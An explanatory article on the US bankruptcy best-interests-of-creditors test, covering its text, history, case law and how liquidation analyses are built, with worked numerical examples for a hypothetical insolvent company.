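# The best-interests-of-creditors test in bankruptcy as a guarantee of individual rationality

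## How a company that cannot pay its debts is wound up or reorganised

The best-interests-of-creditors test is a rule of United States bankruptcy law that applies when a court reorganises an insolvent company. The business usually carries on, and its creditors take less than they are owed. The court can approve the arrangement over some creditors' objections, but each objector must get at least what a liquidation of the company would have paid them. In bargaining theory, an arrangement is individually rational if no party does worse under it than they would have done without it. The test applies this idea to creditors who never agreed to the deal.

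The Bankruptcy Code, which Congress enacted in 1978 as Title 11 of the United States Code, gives a failing company two main options. Under Chapter 7, a trustee closes the company and sells what it owns. Under Chapter 11, the company tries to cut its debts and stay in business. The company usually chooses by filing a petition with a bankruptcy court, though creditors can sometimes file one against it.

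### Who gets paid first

A claim is a creditor's right to payment from the debtor, and claims differ in rank. A secured creditor, such as a mortgage lender, has rights over particular property, the collateral, which the debtor pledged in case it defaulted. An unsecured creditor lent money or delivered goods without such rights, as most trade suppliers do. If the collateral is worth less than the loan, the lender is secured up to the collateral's value and unsecured for the shortfall.

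Congress has also given some unsecured claims priority over others, including the costs of the bankruptcy case, some wages and some taxes. Shareholders come last because their shares are not debts. They get whatever remains after the creditors are paid, which is normally nothing in an insolvent company.

Under Chapter 7, creditors are paid in cash according to this ranking. Secured creditors generally have first call on the proceeds of their collateral, according to *Bankruptcy Basics* (2022), a Congressional Research Service primer. Section 726 of the Bankruptcy Code, *Distribution of property of the estate*, sets the order for everything else. Priority claims come first, then ordinary unsecured claims, then unsecured claims filed late without a good excuse, then fines and punitive damages, then interest for the period since the bankruptcy petition. Anything left goes back to the debtor,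 which for a company means, in effect, its shareholders. Each rank must be paid in full before the next receives anything. If the money runs out partway through a rank, the creditors in it share pro rata (in proportion to their claims).

In *Czyzewski v. Jevic Holding* (2017), the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy judge may not depart from this order by skipping a rank of creditors without their consent, even when dismissing a Chapter 11 case.

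In a hypothetical example, a company owes $50m to a bank, which has security over all its property, and $80m to unsecured creditors. It has shareholders and, for simplicity, no priority claims. If a trustee liquidated the company, selling everything it owns would raise $60m after the costs of selling. The bank would take its $50m, leaving $10m to cover the $80m of unsecured claims.

| Party | What the company owes | What liquidation pays | Cents on the dollar |
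|---|---|---|---|
| Bank (secured) | $50m | $50m | 100 |
| Unsecured creditors | $80m | $10m | 12.5 |
| Shareholders | – | $0 | – |

Unlike an individual, a company gets no discharge in Chapter 7, so its unpaid debts still legally exist after the case, but it has no assets left to pay them.

### What Chapter 11 is trying to save

Suppose the same company is worth $100m if it keeps operating. This going-concern value exceeds the $60m break-up value by $40m. That difference is the surplus, and it exists only if somebody keeps the business running. *Confirmation of a Plan under the Bankruptcy Code* (Coogan, 1982) gives the example of a textile maker whose half-finished cloth may scarcely be worth the cost of taking it off the machines, but once finished may pay off the loan.

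The practitioners' text *The Plan* points out that the law seems to assume a debtor is worth more as a going concern than in liquidation, which is true only some of the time. Some businesses lose money every day they stay open. Chapter 11 also allows the whole company to be sold, and managers who know the assets may handle the sale better than a trustee who is new to them.

In a typical Chapter 11 case those managers stay in charge. The company becomes a "debtor in possession", with most of the powers and duties of a trustee. It runs the business day to day without asking the judge, but needs the court's permission for anything out of the ordinary. For the first 120 days, only the company may file a plan, the document that sets out what each creditor and owner will receive. The court can extend that period to up to 18 months.

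The creditors do not all prefer the same procedure. The bank in the example gets its $50m in a liquidation, so it would take on risk for little gain by waiting for a reorganisation, while the unsecured creditors get only 12.5 cents on the dollar in a liquidation and could gain a great deal from a reorganisation. The Congressional Research Service, citing the law professor Alan Schwartz, reports that in practice senior creditors commonly prefer Chapter 7 and junior creditors Chapter 11.

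### Stopping the race

A bankruptcy petition triggers the automatic stay, which immediately halts lawsuits, seizures and nearly every other attempt to collect debts that predate the petition. The stay gives the debtor what lawyers often call a breathing spell, and it also protects creditors from each other.

Suppose the $80m of unsecured debt is owed to 80 creditors, $1m each, and $10m is left after the bank is paid. Without a stay, the first ten to win a judgment and seize assets would collect in full, and the other seventy would get nothing. Every creditor then has a reason to sue first, even those who think the business is worth saving, and this race destroys value. In 1851 the Georgia Supreme Court approved an order holding back a railroad's creditors, in a case that Coogan treats as a possible origin of American reorganisation law. The judges foresaw disaster if each creditor could sell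 a separate stretch of track, in six counties, to different buyers.

*The Creditors' Bargain Revisited* (Adler, 2018) attributes to the legal scholar Thomas Jackson the influential theory that corporate bankruptcy law is best explained as an implicit bargain among creditors, who as a group prefer a collective process to a "grab race". *The Creditors' Bargain Reconstituted* (2019), a reply to Adler, opens with an account of Jackson's view in which creditors bargaining when the firm started would agree to limit the power of any one of them to force an inefficient liquidation. Some scholars answer that creditors could write such terms into their own contracts, and that the law should let them. Both sides accept that creditors may want a collective procedure, but they disagree about who should supply it.

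The stay also restrains the bank, but a judge can lift it for a secured creditor, for instance when the debtor has no equity in the collateral and does not need it for the reorganisation. The debtor or a trustee can also recover payments made to creditors in the 90 days before the petition, or in the year before it if the recipient was an insider such as a director, subject to various defences.

### How a vote binds the people who lost it

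The plan sorts creditors into classes of substantially similar claims, and they vote by class. U.S. Courts' *Chapter 11*, the federal judiciary's public guide, lists the four usual classes: secured creditors, priority creditors, general unsecured creditors and shareholders. Every member of a class gets the same treatment, except those who agree to something worse.

A class is impaired if the plan changes its members' legal rights, however slightly. If the invented company's plan made the bank wait two extra years for its money, the bank would be impaired even if it was repaid in full with interest. Only impaired classes vote. The law presumes that a class whose rights are unchanged has accepted the plan.

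Before the vote, creditors receive a disclosure statement, which must contain enough information about the company's affairs for them to judge the plan. For a class of creditors to accept the plan, section 1126(c) of the Bankruptcy Code requires votes in favour from at least two-thirds of the claims by amount and more than half by number. Only claims that creditors actually vote count towards these fractions, according to a legislative note in the U.S. Code.

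Counting only returned ballots can make the threshold lower than it sounds. If 40 of the 80 unsecured creditors vote and their claims are equal, 27 yes votes carry the class and bind the 13 who voted no and the 40 who did not vote. The head count matters when claims are unequal. A single lender holding $60m of the $80m would have the required two-thirds by amount, but two small suppliers voting no would be enough to stop it from carrying the class alone.

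The judge then holds a hearing and decides whether to confirm the plan. Section 1129 of the U.S. Code (*Confirmation of plan*) sets many conditions, including good faith and a reasonable prospect that the company will not soon be back in court. If the plan impairs any class of creditors, at least one impaired class must have accepted it, not counting the votes of insiders. Radwan (2025) describes this requirement as a way to ensure some creditor support. Confirmation generally replaces the company's old debts with the promises in the plan, even for creditors who voted against it.

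A majority can bind only the members of its own class. As Coogan puts it, classes A, B and C cannot bind class D. Only the court can do that, through a procedure called cramdown, which adds rules about who shares in the surplus.

### Holdouts, and the opposite danger

Coogan notes that by AD 161 Roman law already allowed a majority of a debtor's creditors, in some circumstances, to accept less than they were owed and bind the rest to the same terms. The case for this rule is clearest when a company tries to manage without it.

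Outside bankruptcy, a company generally cannot reduce a creditor's claim unless that creditor agrees. Suppose the invented company asks each of its 80 unsecured creditors to give up half. If they all sign, it owes them $40m and the bank $50m, a total of $90m against a business worth $100m, and it survives. But if one creditor refuses while the other 79 sign, the debts come to $90.5m, the company is still solvent, and she collects $1m while the others get $500,000 each. Each of the 80 therefore has a reason to refuse if she expects the others to sign. If more than 20 refuse, the debts exceed $100m, the rescue fails, and the company heads for liquidation, where unsecured creditors would get 12.5 cents on the dollar.

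This is the holdout problem, and it arises when each creditor reasons individually, even if none is malicious or stupid. Coogan describes a partial remedy that practitioners use, an out-of-court deal that takes effect once holders of, say, 85 percent of the debt have signed. The company pays off the remaining 15 percent in cash or on a faster schedule. This can work when there are few creditors, but it rewards those who refused to sign.

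Delay makes a holdout stronger because the $100m shrinks while people argue. Legislative statements from 1978, reprinted in the U.S. Code, record the complaint that companies caught in long proceedings under the older law deteriorated badly. A company in trouble has to keep its skilled managers, find credit and look healthy to customers, and all of that gets harder with each month in court. A creditor who can block a deal can therefore demand payment for agreeing to it, and a binding vote removes most of what that creditor could charge.

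Lubben (2022) argues in *Holdout Panic* that the restructuring profession has become so afraid of holdouts that it no longer keeps the system in balance. Lubben complains, among other things, that courts now accept restructuring support agreements that treat consenting creditors far better than dissenting ones. The word "holdout" can mislead here, because a creditor who votes no may be seeking a bribe or may honestly think that the plan undervalues the company or favours somebody else, and a judge cannot tell which from the ballots.

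The power to bind a minority is also dangerous, because members of a class can have the same kind of claim but quite different interests. Suppose 60 of the 80 unsecured creditors are suppliers who hope to go on selling to the company for years, and the other 20 are former landlords who will never deal with it again. A plan offers the whole class 5 cents on the dollar. The suppliers vote yes because future orders are worth more to them than the old invoices, and they win because they make up three-quarters of the class by both amount and number. Each landlord gets $50,000 instead of the $125,000 a liquidation would have paid.

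The other safeguards would probably not help the landlords. The plan treats every member of the class identically, so it satisfies the rule of equal treatment. The court may disregard votes cast in bad faith, but wanting to keep a customer is hardly bad faith. The landlords also cannot count on the suppliers to defend the value of unsecured claims, because the suppliers expect to make their money from future sales to the company.

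The best-interests test protects the landlords because it sets a minimum recovery for each creditor separately. *The Plan* stresses that the test applies to the individual creditor and not to the class, so a lone dissenter who can show that Chapter 7 would have paid more can defeat a plan that nearly everyone else supported. In the invented company, that minimum is 12.5 cents on the dollar, and the plan offering 5 cents fails if even one landlord has voted against it.

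## What the best-interests test requires, word by word

Congress put the best-interests test into one sentence, section 1129(a)(7) of the Bankruptcy Code. For any holder of a claim or share, let V be the value, on the plan's effective date, of what the holder would receive under the plan, and let L be the amount the holder would receive if the company were liquidated under Chapter 7 on that date. The plan passes the test if V ≥ L for every holder in an impaired class who has not accepted the plan.

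Suppose one of the invented company's unsecured creditors is a supplier with a claim of $8m, a tenth of the $80m total. Liquidation would leave $10m for the unsecured creditors, so the supplier's L, which is its floor, is $1m. Most of the phrases in the U.S. Code's *§ 1129. Confirmation of plan* concern either who can insist on such a floor or how a judge should measure V and L.

### Who can insist on the minimum

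The words "each holder" prevent a class vote from waiving an individual creditor's minimum. The House committee behind the 1978 bill explained that a holder may accept less than liquidation value, but that doing so does not bind the class. AFBNJ's *Best Interests of Creditors Test Section 1129a7* (2021), a presentation for New Jersey's federal bar, cites the Supreme Court's 1999 *LaSalle* decision for the same reading.

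Suppose the invented company's plan pays unsecured creditors 11 cents on the dollar, and all of them vote for it except the supplier. The supplier would get $880,000, which is $120,000 too little, so the judge cannot confirm the plan. Because creditors in a class must be treated equally, the company cannot raise only the supplier's payment. Unless some of the others agree to take less, the supplier's refusal means the company has to raise the whole class to 12.5 cents, which costs an extra $1.2m.

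The exception for a holder who "has accepted" does not cover one who doesn't vote. In *In re Crowthers McCall Pattern, Inc*, the New York bankruptcy judge Buschman (1990) considered the plan of a company that made home sewing patterns. Every creditor who voted had voted yes, but the holders of $523,250 of the company's debentures (unsecured bonds) had not voted. Buschman ruled that the test still protected these holders. By the same reasoning, the 40 unsecured creditors who did not return their ballots in the earlier example would each still be guaranteed at least $125,000.

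Shareholders have the same right, though it is rarely worth anything in an insolvent company. Reginald Lewis, who objected to the *Crowthers McCall* plan, owned common stock. A liquidation would have had to raise at least $97m before common shareholders received anything, and Buschman valued the assets at between $71.6m and $81.5m, so L was zero for Lewis.

A 1978 legislative statement, reprinted in the U.S. Code, adds that the test protects both dissenting members of a class that accepted the plan and members of a class that rejected it. It explains that rejecting classes need the test, even though cramdown has its own protections for whole classes, because in "rare cramdown cases" a class would receive more in a liquidation than in the reorganisation.

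This could happen if the invented company were worth only $55m as a going concern but $60m broken up. A plan might give the bank $50m, the unsecured creditors the remaining $5m and the shareholders nothing. It would satisfy the absolute priority rule, which bars payments to anyone ranking below a rejecting unsecured class until that class is paid in full. But the supplier would get $500,000 instead of the $1m it would receive in a liquidation, so the plan would fail the best-interests test, which here prevents the company from staying open at its creditors' expense.

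### What counts as payment

The judge counts only what a creditor gets "on account of such claim". If the plan pays the supplier $900,000, and the supplier also expects to earn $300,000 from new orders, the natural reading is that V is still $900,000, because the extra profit would come from future sales rather than from the old debt.

The payment can be any "property of a value", so it need not be cash. The House committee noted that it may include the debtor's own securities, such as new shares. The 1978 legislative statement gives "property" its "broadest sense" when discussing the cramdown rules, which use the same word. It also says that some securities are difficult to value, and that for cramdown a judge need only find a reasonable likelihood that they are worth enough.

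This flexibility puts dissenters at risk, because Chapter 7 pays in cash while a plan may pay in shares whose value depends on a forecast. Suppose the plan leaves the bank with a $50m loan and gives the unsecured creditors all the shares. A judge who believes the business is worth $100m would value the shares at $50m and the supplier's tenth at $5m, and would confirm the plan. If the business is really worth $58m, the supplier's shares are worth $800,000, which is below the floor.

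The judge measures V "as of the effective date of the plan", and so has to discount later payments. Suppose the supplier is to receive $400,000 at the end of each of the next three years, or $1.2m in all. At a discount rate of 8 percent a year, those payments are worth about $1.03m on that date and the plan passes, but at 10 percent they are worth about $995,000 and it fails. The test also compares values only on that date, so if the supplier took shares that turn out to be worthless two years later, the test gives it no right to the missing $1m.

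### The comparison with Chapter 7

"Not less than" means a tie is enough. A plan that pays the supplier exactly $1m passes the test, no matter who gets the $40m surplus.

The phrase "liquidated under chapter 7" brings in all the rules about who gets paid in a liquidation, as well as the sale prices. The House committee expected judges to apply the provisions on late claims, penalties and subordination, which ranks one debt behind another. In *Crowthers McCall*, the debentures ranked behind notes held by the insurer Travelers, which claimed $42.8m. At the low end of Buschman's valuation, Travelers would have taken everything that would otherwise have gone to the debenture holders. At the high end, they would have shared $7.2m. The plan allotted them $12.5m, less a reserve, so it passed the test.

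Congress specified a liquidation "on such date", meaning the plan's effective date. Buschman doubted that this meant a one-day fire sale, because a real trustee can take time to sell assets in an orderly way.

Chapter 7 is also the only alternative the judge has to consider. AFBNJ cites *Crowthers McCall* for this rule. Buschman's opinion does not put it in those terms, but the section mentions no other comparison. The supplier therefore cannot defeat a plan that pays it $1m by showing that a rival Chapter 11 plan would have paid $3m. If two plans meet the requirements for confirmation, though, section 1129(c) directs the judge to consider the preferences of creditors and shareholders in choosing between them.

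### An exception for some secured lenders

The test works differently for a class of secured creditors that elects under section 1111(b)(2) to have its claims treated as fully secured. The 1978 legislative statement gives the example of a lender that advanced $15m against property then worth $18m and now worth $12m. Normally the lender would have a secured claim for $12m and an unsecured claim for $3m. If its class makes the election, the lender has a secured claim for the whole $15m and keeps a lien (a right over the property) for that amount. A court can then impose a plan on it if the payments total at least $15m, even if they are worth only $12m today.

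In return, the lender gives up its unsecured claim. If unsecured creditors would get 12.5 cents on the dollar in Chapter 7, a liquidation would pay this lender $12m plus $375,000, so a plan worth $12m to the lender would fail the ordinary test. Congress therefore set the floor for these lenders at the value of their interest in the collateral, which here is $12m.

A lender might make this choice because it expects the property to recover in value. If the price rises to $16m and the company then defaults, the lien covers whatever remains unpaid of the $15m, even if that exceeds the old value of $12m.

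### From "the creditors" to "each holder"

The name of the test is much older than its present wording. The Bankruptcy Act of 1898 allowed a bankrupt to offer creditors a composition, a deal to settle their claims on new terms, often for part payment. A majority of creditors, by both number and amount of claims, could accept it. Under section 12(d), the judge then had to confirm it if satisfied, among other things, that it was "for the best interests of the creditors".

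Congress did not explain how to decide what is in creditors' best interests. The court in *In re H. J. Arrington Co* (1902) called the judge's duty one of "more than ordinary delicacy and difficulty", because creditors naturally feel as competent as a judge to decide what is good for them.

In 1938 Congress replaced these provisions with Chapter XI, which Coogan describes as essentially a composition between a debtor and its unsecured creditors. Chapter XI kept the old phrase, and courts came to interpret it as a comparison with liquidation value. Under Chapter X, a separate and stricter chapter that applied mainly to publicly traded companies, no class could keep anything unless every class ahead of it had received full compensation.

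Lubben (2025), in *A New Deal for Corporate Bankruptcy*, recounts how big businesses took over Chapter XI, which Congress had designed for small ones. Congress endorsed the change in the 1978 Code, which put companies of every size under a new Chapter 11 modelled on Chapter XI. The new chapter kept the liquidation floor, which now applies to the largest reorganisations.

The House committee wrote that its bill kept the old test but "spells out precisely what is intended". The Senate committee, working on a different version, wanted the test to cover secured claims and shares too, because a Chapter 11 plan can change them. The 1898 wording arguably let a judge approve a deal that was good for creditors as a group but bad for one of them. The final text, enacted in 1978, also replaced "the creditors" with "each holder", which gives each creditor its own guaranteed minimum.

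### Who has to prove it

The supplier does not strictly have to prove that a liquidation would pay it more. Buschman placed the burden of proof on the plan's proponents, who had to show by a preponderance of the evidence (that is, more likely than not) that the plan met the test. The court in *In re Marshall* likewise put the burden on the debtor for each confirmation requirement. Buschman also recognised an independent duty to examine the issue, whether or not Lewis had standing to raise it.

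The proponents need evidence, but a court will demand only so much of it. Lewis complained that the pattern company had not asked its competitors what they would pay for its assets in a liquidation. Buschman replied that asking them could ruin the business, because customers and employees might leave once they heard the word "liquidation".

Buschman found that the plan passed the test but refused to confirm it on the existing vote. The liquidation analysis sent to creditors had put the debenture holders' payout at zero, when it might have been as much as $7.2m. Buschman ordered a corrected analysis and a new ballot. A creditor who accepts a plan gives up the guarantee of receiving at least what liquidation would pay, and can hardly make that choice sensibly if the estimate of that amount is badly wrong.

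Even a plan to liquidate the company needs a comparison with Chapter 7. Lafferty and Taylor (2020), sitting on a bankruptcy appeals panel for the western United States, heard a dispute over a creditors' committee's plan to liquidate the Farwest Pump Company. The lower court had reasoned that such a plan necessarily pays full liquidation value. According to the American Bankruptcy Institute, Lafferty found this inadequate because the lower court had made no numerical comparison. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, since one way of liquidating a company can be slower or more expensive than another.

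### Farmers, individuals, railroads and cities

Other parts of the Bankruptcy Code contain versions of the same test, which differ in whom they protect and what baseline they use.

| Debtor | Section | Who gets the floor | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in Chapter 11 | 1129(a)(7) | Each holder in an impaired class who has not accepted | Chapter 7 liquidation |
| Family farmer | 1225(a)(4) | Each holder of an unsecured claim | Chapter 7 liquidation |
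| Individual with regular income | 1325(a)(4) | Each holder of an unsecured claim | Chapter 7 liquidation |
| Railroad | 1173(a)(2) | Each creditor and shareholder | Sale of all operating lines |
| City or other municipality | 943(b)(7) | Creditors in general | None specified |

The farmers' version, *11 U.S.C. § 1225 Confirmation of Plan*, has no exception for creditors who have accepted the plan, because unsecured creditors do not vote on these plans. In *In Re Fauth*, the Small Business Administration, a federal lender, objected to a farm plan that offered unsecured creditors $15,021 over three years. It argued that about $40,000 of machinery was free of liens and would go to unsecured creditors in a liquidation. The court rejected the argument because the farmers' liquidation analysis showed nothing left after the secured creditors were paid.

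Unsecured farm creditors also have a right beyond the floor. If one objects and the plan does not pay its claim in full, the farmer must generally commit at least three years of projected disposable income to the plan.

Section 1325(a)(4) is the individuals' version of the test. It applies in Chapter 13, under which people with regular income repay some of their debts over several years. The section guarantees creditors only a minimum. The court in *In re Gale* (1981) warned that the label "best interests" might suggest that creditors must get the most the debtor can pay. That warning also applies to companies.

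Congress chose a higher baseline for railroads. Under *11 U.S.C. § 1173 Confirmation of plan*, each creditor and shareholder must get at least what they would receive if all the operating lines were sold and the proceeds distributed in Chapter 7 order. The House committee reasoned that a railroad cannot sell its assets for scrap to pay its creditors, so the comparison should use its value as a going concern. If the invented company were a railroad whose working lines would fetch $95m, $45m would remain after the bank's $50m. The supplier's floor would rise from $1m to $4.5m, although its claim and its rank would not change.

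A city cannot be liquidated under Chapter 7. Nobody can auction its streets and police stations to pay creditors, and it will keep collecting taxes after the case ends. The U.S. Code's *§ 943. Confirmation* requires only that a city's plan be "in the best interests of creditors" and feasible. This wording is close to that of 1898, and it doesn't mention each holder or give a formula. According to a legislative statement from 1978, the phrase does not mean liquidation value here, and judges should look instead to two cases from the 1940s about a drainage district and an irrigation district, and make their findings as detailed as possible.

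In *Kelley v. Everglades Drainage District* (1943), the Supreme Court wanted findings about future tax revenue because creditors would have to be paid from it. Courts also commonly ask whether creditors would do better if the judge dismissed the case and left each of them to pursue the city separately. To establish its minimum, a supplier with an $8m claim against a city therefore has to argue about how much the city could raise in taxes and how much of that money the city needs to keep running, rather than calculate the proceeds of a hypothetical sale.

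## How courts construct a liquidation that does not happen

The minimum that a company's creditors must receive is based on a hypothetical liquidation, so somebody has to estimate what the sale would raise. The debtor's financial adviser usually does this in a liquidation analysis, which goes to creditors with the disclosure statement. Morrow, Kreatschman and Hojnakci (2003), in *A Simplified Approach to the Best-interests Test in Complex Bankruptcies*, describe the method from their work at the advisory firm AlixPartners. The adviser estimates what the assets would fetch, subtracts the costs of the liquidation, and allocates the rest to creditors by rank.

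### From the assets to the payout

The calculation for the invented company might look like this, with made-up recovery rates that produce the $60m in the earlier example.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Customers' unpaid bills (80% of $30m) | $24m |
| Stock (40% of $40m) | $16m |
| Machinery (30% of $50m) | $15m |
| Land and buildings (75% of $12m) | $9m |
| Brand and customer lists | $2m |
| Gross proceeds | $66m |
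| Trustee's fee | –$2m |
| Staff, rent and professional fees | –$4m |
| Net proceeds | $60m |
| Payment to the bank | –$50m |
| Left for $80m of unsecured claims | $10m |

Congress capped the trustee's fee on a sliding scale that falls to 3 percent of anything above $1m, so the cap here is about $2m. A trustee may deserve less than the cap. In *In re Sierra-Cal*, Klein (1997) considered a company that had sold its hotel and had $675,000 to distribute. The cap was $37,000, but Klein doubted that a trustee could justify more than $10,000 for such a simple job.

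The other costs depend on how long the liquidation takes. Someone has to sell the assets, wind up the company's affairs and close the bankruptcy case, and employees who know they are losing their jobs have little reason to stay. Morrow and colleagues consider it reasonable to budget for bonuses of 50 percent or more of base pay to keep essential employees. These costs are paid before unsecured creditors get anything, so a higher estimate lowers the minimum a plan must pay them.

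A trustee can also bring lawsuits, including suits to recover payments the company made to some creditors shortly before its petition. Suppose the trustee would recover $2m of such payments, after costs. Creditors who return money regain claims for the same amount, so $12m would cover $82m of claims, and the payout would rise from 12.5 to 14.6 cents on the dollar. Creditors who received no early payments therefore want a high estimate of the recoveries, while those who did want the plan to waive the lawsuits. Morrow and colleagues advise considering the likely defences as well as the total paid. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *§ 1129(a)(7)*, a digest of rulings, lists a 2022 case in which Lapeer Aviation's plan failed the test because it gave no assurance that the debtors would keep pursuing certain lawsuits.

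A shutdown also creates claims that would not exist if the business stayed open. A trustee who closes the company's shops breaks their leases, and the landlords can claim damages. If closure added $20m of unsecured claims, the original $10m would be shared among $100m of claims, and the payout would fall to 10 cents on the dollar. These added claims therefore lower the minimum that the plan must pay each existing creditor.

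The remainder goes to creditors in the Chapter 7 order of priority. Some of their claims may still be in dispute, and the court must estimate the value of those too. A former tenant of the hotel company claimed $175,000, and Klein gave the claim an even chance of success and counted it as $87,500. The tenant could not vote on the plan without the court's permission, but the best-interests test still protected the tenant.

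### High and low cases

Because all these figures are uncertain, an adviser normally prepares a low case and a high case. Suppose the invented company's net proceeds could range from $56m to $64m, and its unsecured claims from $70m to $90m. These extremes give four combinations.

| | Claims of $70m | Claims of $90m |
|---|---|---|
| Net proceeds of $56m | 8.6 cents | 6.7 cents |
| Net proceeds of $64m | 20 cents | 15.6 cents |

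According to Morrow and colleagues, the convention is to pair low proceeds with low claims and high proceeds with high claims. This gives a range of 8.6 to 15.6 cents on the dollar. Pairing low proceeds with high claims and high proceeds with low claims gives 6.7 to 20 cents. A plan that pays 17 cents exceeds the whole first range but falls below the top of the second.

Morrow and colleagues prefer the first convention because a liquidation is unlikely to bring both the best prices and the fewest claims. They also worry that the wider range could make liquidation look better than the plan when it isn't. Their reasoning seems right for the top of the range but less convincing for the bottom, because a chaotic shutdown could easily depress prices and multiply claims at the same time. But only the top matters to whether a plan passes the test, and the first convention lowers it. That favors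 the company, whose own adviser chooses the convention.

### Disputes over what would happen

An adviser also has to decide how people would behave in the imagined liquidation and which rules would bind them. The dispute in *Sierra-Cal* was over section 502(d) of the Bankruptcy Code, which requires the court to disallow all of a creditor's claims until the creditor gives back any payment or lien that a trustee could undo.

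Several of the hotel company's creditors had ties to its president, Carl Corzan. One of them, SCF, had a $223,000 claim secured by a mortgage and a $66,000 claim secured by furnishings. SCF had not properly recorded its lien on the furnishings, and the debtor had paid it at least $10,000 without the court's permission. A trustee could have undone both the lien and the payment.

Klein calculated that a liquidation would pay ordinary unsecured creditors about 56 percent of their claims if SCF's claims were included. The plan offered them payments worth between 90 and 100 percent, so it would have passed. But Klein held that section 502(d) applies in a hypothetical liquidation as it does in a real one, which removed all of SCF's claims, including the mortgage. The unsecured creditors would then receive full payment with interest, so the plan failed. Klein did not need to hold a trial on SCF's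 claims first, because a judge may engage in "rational speculation" about which claims a trustee would challenge and how successfully.

This result is open to question because SCF could have ended the disallowance by returning the money and giving up the lien, and a creditor with a $223,000 mortgage claim at stake probably would have. On Klein's figures, the unsecured creditors would then have received about 75 percent, and the plan would have passed. Klein's footnotes also appear to subtract $40,000 of expenses twice. Subtracting them once raises the 56 percent to 98 percent and the 75 percent to 99 percent, which makes the comparison with the plan too close to decide unless SCF's claims are disallowed.

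For a corporate group, the result of the test can depend on whether the court imagines liquidating the companies separately or together. The statute refers to liquidating "the debtor", in the singular, and most creditors have a claim against only one company in a group. Suppose company A has assets of $30m and debts of $30m, while its sister company B has assets of $10m and debts of $50m. If they were liquidated separately, A would pay its creditors in full and B would pay 20 cents on the dollar. If their assets and debts were pooled, all creditors would get 50 cents. A plan that pays everyone 60 cents passes if the court pools the companies, but A's dissenting creditors would get 40 cents less on the dollar than in a separate liquidation.

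Morrow and colleagues accept that each company arguably needs its own liquidation analysis, a daunting task when a group has hundreds of companies. They suggest grouping companies that have the same creditors. Separate analyses must also account for what the companies owe each other. These debts cancel out when the companies are pooled, but they can determine who gets paid when each company is analyzed separately, especially since debts between the companies that arose after the petition rank ahead of ordinary unsecured claims. Few groups keep accounts for each company, so the adviser may have to start from balance sheets that the tax department prepared for state authorities.

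Some assets have no reliable price. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Massachusetts, in *In re Joseph R. Mullins*, had to value the debtor's partial stakes in affordable-housing developments. If a liquidation would have paid the creditors in full, they were also owed interest for the length of the case, which the plan did not offer. Two experts, neither of whom had valued this kind of asset before, started from the same property valuations and made the same deductions for an orderly sale and its costs. One then usually took off 15 percent for lack of control and 25 percent because the stakes were hard to sell. The other usually took off 5 and 15 percent. Applied one after the other, these discounts leave about $64 or $81 of every $100. The first expert arrived at a payout of 98.54 percent, just below the point where interest would become due, but the judge found that a liquidation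 would pay in full.

The bankrupt cryptocurrency lender Celsius had issued its own token, and its holders' claims depended on the token's value. Suppose a company has $60m to distribute, $100m of other claims, and 100 million tokens in its customers' accounts. If each token is worth $1, claims total $200m and everyone gets 30 cents on the dollar. If each is worth 20 cents, claims total $120m, so the other creditors get 50 cents on the dollar, while token holders get 10 cents per token instead of 30. In November 2023, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute, the court accepted a settlement on the token's value and found that the plan passed the best-interests test. The court reasoned that the token had only speculative value when Celsius filed for bankruptcy, and that the market price did not indicate that value.

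A plan can pass the best-interests test even if its liquidation analysis is wrong. In the sewing-pattern case before Buschman, the analysis valued the assets one by one and estimated that a liquidation would raise $35.5m, although there was a bid of $45m for the whole business. The plan passed the test, but Buschman ordered a new vote because of the error. Klein likewise treated poor disclosure as a separate reason to reject the hotel company's plan, and held that whoever proposes a plan must tell creditors about any section 502(d) problem they know of, even if it involves their own affiliates.

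### Claims against somebody else

Creditors often have rights against people other than the debtor, such as a parent company that guaranteed a loan or a director who deceived them. A plan may cancel these rights through a third-party release, often because the person it protects is contributing money. A Chapter 7 trustee could not cancel them. The American College of Bankruptcy explains that such claims do not belong to the debtor's estate, so the estate's representative cannot sue on them or settle them.

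Suppose the owner of the invented company had guaranteed its $8m debt to the supplier, and the guarantee is worth $3m. A plan offers the supplier $2m and cancels the guarantee. A liquidation would pay the supplier only $1m but leave the guarantee in place, so the supplier would have $4m in all, $2m more than the plan offers.

A fuller version of the test would count these rights on both sides. Let P and C be what a creditor receives under the plan and in Chapter 7, and let Rp and Rc be the value of the rights against other people that the creditor keeps in each case. The plan passes if P + Rp ≥ C + Rc. Here 2 + 0 is less than 1 + 3, so the plan fails. The company could fix this by leaving the guarantee alone or by paying the supplier $4m. More generally, a baseline has to include everything the arrangement takes away. Otherwise, the arrangement can take something without compensation and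 still appear to harm nobody.

Bernstein (2010) adopted this fuller comparison in *In re Quigley Co., Inc*. Quigley, a subsidiary of the drug company Pfizer, had sold materials containing asbestos, and its plan would have protected Pfizer from certain claims arising from Quigley's products. Horwitz, writing for the law firm Weil, reports that Bernstein relied on the word "retain" in the statute. The judge must compare what creditors would keep as well as what they would receive, so the liquidation analysis had to include the value of any claims against Pfizer that the plan would release or limit.

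Bernstein's reading fits better with a rule meant to protect each creditor from loss, though there is a textual argument against it. The test counts only what a holder gets "on account of such claim", and a guarantee from somebody else is arguably a separate right. But excluding such guarantees would let a plan count Pfizer's contribution in the payout to creditors while leaving out the claims they gave up in exchange.

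But it does not forbid releases. In June 2013, according to SRZ, the law firm that represented Quigley, Bernstein approved a later plan that barred further Quigley-related asbestos claims against Pfizer. Congress has expressly allowed some protection of this kind in asbestos cases.

The mortgage company Ditech proposed a Chapter 11 plan that would sell loans free of certain homeowners' claims. In 2005 Congress had barred sales under section 363 from wiping out some of these consumer rights, but the court held that this limit did not apply to sales through a Chapter 11 plan. A Chapter 7 trustee would have had to use section 363, so in a liquidation the homeowners could have kept rights against the buyer. Jones Day's *Section 363 Does Not Apply* (2019) reports that the court at first refused to confirm the plan because Ditech could not show that the homeowners would do as well as in Chapter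 7. The court approved the plan after Ditech increased the funding.

*In re Washington Mutual, Inc* (2011), decided by the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, concerned the parent company of a failed savings bank. Judge Mary Walrath, like Bernstein, included in the comparison claims that the plan would release but that would survive a Chapter 7 case. It also mattered who owned each claim. The debtor could settle its own claims against JPMorgan Chase and federal regulators, and Jones Day's *In re Washington Mutual, Inc* (2011) reports that Walrath found those releases reasonable. But in an earlier case, *Zenith*, Walrath had held that a plan could not release a creditor's direct claim against a third party without that creditor's consent. In January 2011 Walrath approved the main settlement as fair but refused to confirm the plan because of other deficiencies.

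### Purdue Pharma

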